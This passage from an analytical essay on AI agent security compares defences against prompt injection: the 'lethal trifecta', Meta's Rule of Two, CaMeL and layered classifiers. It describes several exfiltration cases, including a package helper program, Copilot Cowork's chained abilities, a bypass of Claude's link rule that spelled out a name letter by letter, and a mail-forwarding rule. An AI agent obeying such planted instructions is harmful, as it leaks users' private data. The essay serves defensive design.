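This sequence is sensible, and it separates adding users from expanding access. However, the lessons IMDA reports from the first phase concern network settings, tiresome approval prompts and awkward installation, and don't include an incident rate. Dayos assigned 60% of its support tickets to full automation, 30% to human approval and 10% to people alone, but these percentages don't measure how often the agent fails.

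### The case for barring some combinations

A stronger view is that prompt injection makes part of this evidence irrelevant. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal a user's data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He explains that models follow instructions in any text they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so no set of tests can cover them all. Vendors often advertise that their security products stop 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security.

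Willison concludes that users should avoid the combination altogether. One of his examples is an official connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that had all three abilities by itself. It could open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

The disagreement depends partly on whether security resembles other engineering. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page that collects his blog entries on the subject, Willison discusses an Economist article that urged AI developers to imitate Victorian engineers, who overbuilt to allow for unreliable iron. He objects that this approach doesn't suit security, because an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that get through. His objection is convincing for prompt injection, but it doesn't apply to overeager actions and honest mistakes, where nobody is searching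 for failures and a low measured rate can be taken at face value.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete a mailbox without reading it. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

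Meta works through an email agent of its own. Each way of following the rule takes something away from the user:

| Property removed | What the agent does instead | What the user gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers | A friend forwards a malicious message |
| Private data | Works in a test environment | Nearly all the benefit | Little that affects the user |
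| Outside action | Sends only to trusted people, or after the user checks the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts | The user approves a bad draft without reading it |

Meta acknowledges the weakness in the last row and says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent that meets the rule could still send the wrong contract to a trusted client. The rule therefore replaces part of the attack testing on the ladder, but none of the field record.

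### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep all three abilities while limiting what planted text can do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content and extracts particular facts from it. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks a written policy to decide whether to allow the call.

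Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting starts at three. The plan is to read the chat, have the second model extract the address, and send the message. A malicious post in the chat can't add a step that forwards the user's files, because the plan was made before the agent read the chat. The post might trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. But the software has labeled that address as untrusted, and a policy against sending to untrusted addresses would stop the message.

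The same policy would stop the message even if the address were really Bob's, because the address came from the same chat. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot rewrite the plan and that every action obeys the policies, but not that the policies are right or that the extracted facts are true. It also checks each tool call separately. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that it can't naturally express a rule such as "every open incident must eventually be closed", so they add a step that checks the whole plan before it runs.

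*AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences on office-style tasks with both fixed and newly generated attacks, gives some idea of how much a stronger defence can reduce task completion. With no attack under way, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 38.6% of its tasks under a defence called CaMeL and 59.6% under another called DRIFT. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40.4% and 45.6%. Attacks succeeded at most 0.8% of the time against CaMeL and 2.8% against DRIFT. Using CaMeL instead of DRIFT therefore lowered the maximum attack success rate by about two percentage points, but it reduced task completion by 21 points for the DeepSeek agent and about five for the Haiku agent.

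The comparison may understate CaMeL's advantage, because a stronger attacker could succeed more often against a defence that relies on a model's judgment but still couldn't rewrite CaMeL's plan. CaMeL's drawback is hard to dismiss, though, because some requests don't suit a fixed plan. If the user says "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for", the first model has to write the plan without seeing what the landlord asked.

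CaMeL's other drawbacks are easier to accept. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on a typical task CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent on GPT-4o. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than lighter defences. The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls specifying these formats a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. That is fair for a developer's own tools, but less so for a directory of outside connectors whose owners keep changing them.

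### Do layered defences make strict limits unnecessary?

Anthropic's staff have argued most directly for layered defences. Before the company published its August 2026 results for auto mode, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote after the announcement that Anthropic should have titled it "defeating the lethal trifecta". The evidence was the outside test in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. On this view, a developer that bars useful combinations of permissions gives up a great deal to prevent attacks that its defences already stop.

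Suppose an agent has three layers of defence that each stop 95% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. But if the same text fools both the agent's model and the model that checks its actions, the second layer adds very little. Attackers look for such text, and the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues beat most of the filters it faced. The 720 failed attempts can't show that the layers would fail independently against an attack written to beat all of them.

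Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, and the helper steals data. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request would classify running the helper as routine preparation for the tests the user wanted.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, supports both sides. It restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests with fixed rules, which makes it harder for a successful prompt injection to send data out. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said that it "is not meant for everyone" and makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful, a tradeoff he considers worthwhile for people at higher risk. Willison approves of the design but says its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

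Developers who rely on layers often turn to fixed limits when something goes wrong. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found ways to steal data, and says that companies usually fixed the problem by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI restricted the terminal in ChatGPT agent before launch for the same reason. AWS recommends placing fixed limits outside the agent, so that every interaction passes through them, though it expects that specialised agents might later replace some of them.

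Meta's exception also narrows the disagreement. A browser agent has all three properties in Meta's rule almost by definition, so the rule would require supervision. Anthropic replaced most of the approval prompts in Claude in Chrome with a classifier, but it is unclear whether a classifier counts as a reliable means of validation. Meta hopes oversight agents will eventually qualify. A person clicking through prompts may be even less reliable, since the testers in Anthropic's study readily approved dangerous commands.

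Which argument applies should depend on the size of the possible loss. If the worst an attack could cause is an afternoon restoring calendar entries, evidence that strong attackers rarely succeed is enough. If one newsletter could empty thousands of mailboxes, the developer should block the outbound route by default, because no affordable test can rule out a single successful attack.

### Permissions that are safe alone and dangerous together

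Fixed limits fail too, usually because somebody overlooked a way around them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent, could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could display images from outside websites, and the agent could also create file links that worked without a password. Willison describes how an attacker could combine these three abilities to obtain the user's files when the user opened the email. Reviewers who checked each ability separately might well have approved all three. Emailing the user's own inbox, for example, seems harmless because no outsider receives anything.

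Claude's web tool had a similar flaw. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned or a page it had already opened contained. This rule stopped attackers from having Claude build an address out of private data. The researcher Ayush Paul bypassed it with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links in order. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had opened.

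The setting matters as much as the tools. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security company's analysis of the beta, describes a tool that lists the network requests a page makes. The list is an ordinary debugging aid on a public page, but in a browser logged in to the user's accounts it can include the codes that keep the user signed in.

Email makes such combinations hard to avoid because an inbox contains both private data and untrusted content. Reading, the lowest step on the ladder, already supplies two parts of the trifecta, so any permission that lets data leave the inbox completes it. That may happen before the agent has permission to send email. If "reversible changes" includes mail settings, for instance, the agent could create a rule that forwards every new message to a stranger, and deleting the rule later would not recover the messages already forwarded.

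A developer therefore has to test each new permission together with those it has already granted. It doesn't need to test all 64 combinations of six permissions, because removing a permission seldom gives an attacker new options. Testing the largest set that any user can switch on therefore covers most of the smaller ones. The email agent needs one round of attacks at each of the six steps, with all the earlier permissions on.

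This shortcut doesn't work for agents that connect to thousands of outside apps. Four thousand apps form almost 8 million pairs, and no user will have the same selection as the test account. The harness can instead track what has happened in a session. Once the agent has read both private data and untrusted text, the harness can block any tool that communicates externally, or require approval. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they have, so that software can apply the rule automatically. Directory labels already show which tools can write or reach the public internet, but a tool that reads customer support tickets would also need labels for private data and untrusted content. If its developer left one off, the harness would let the session continue without applying the limit.
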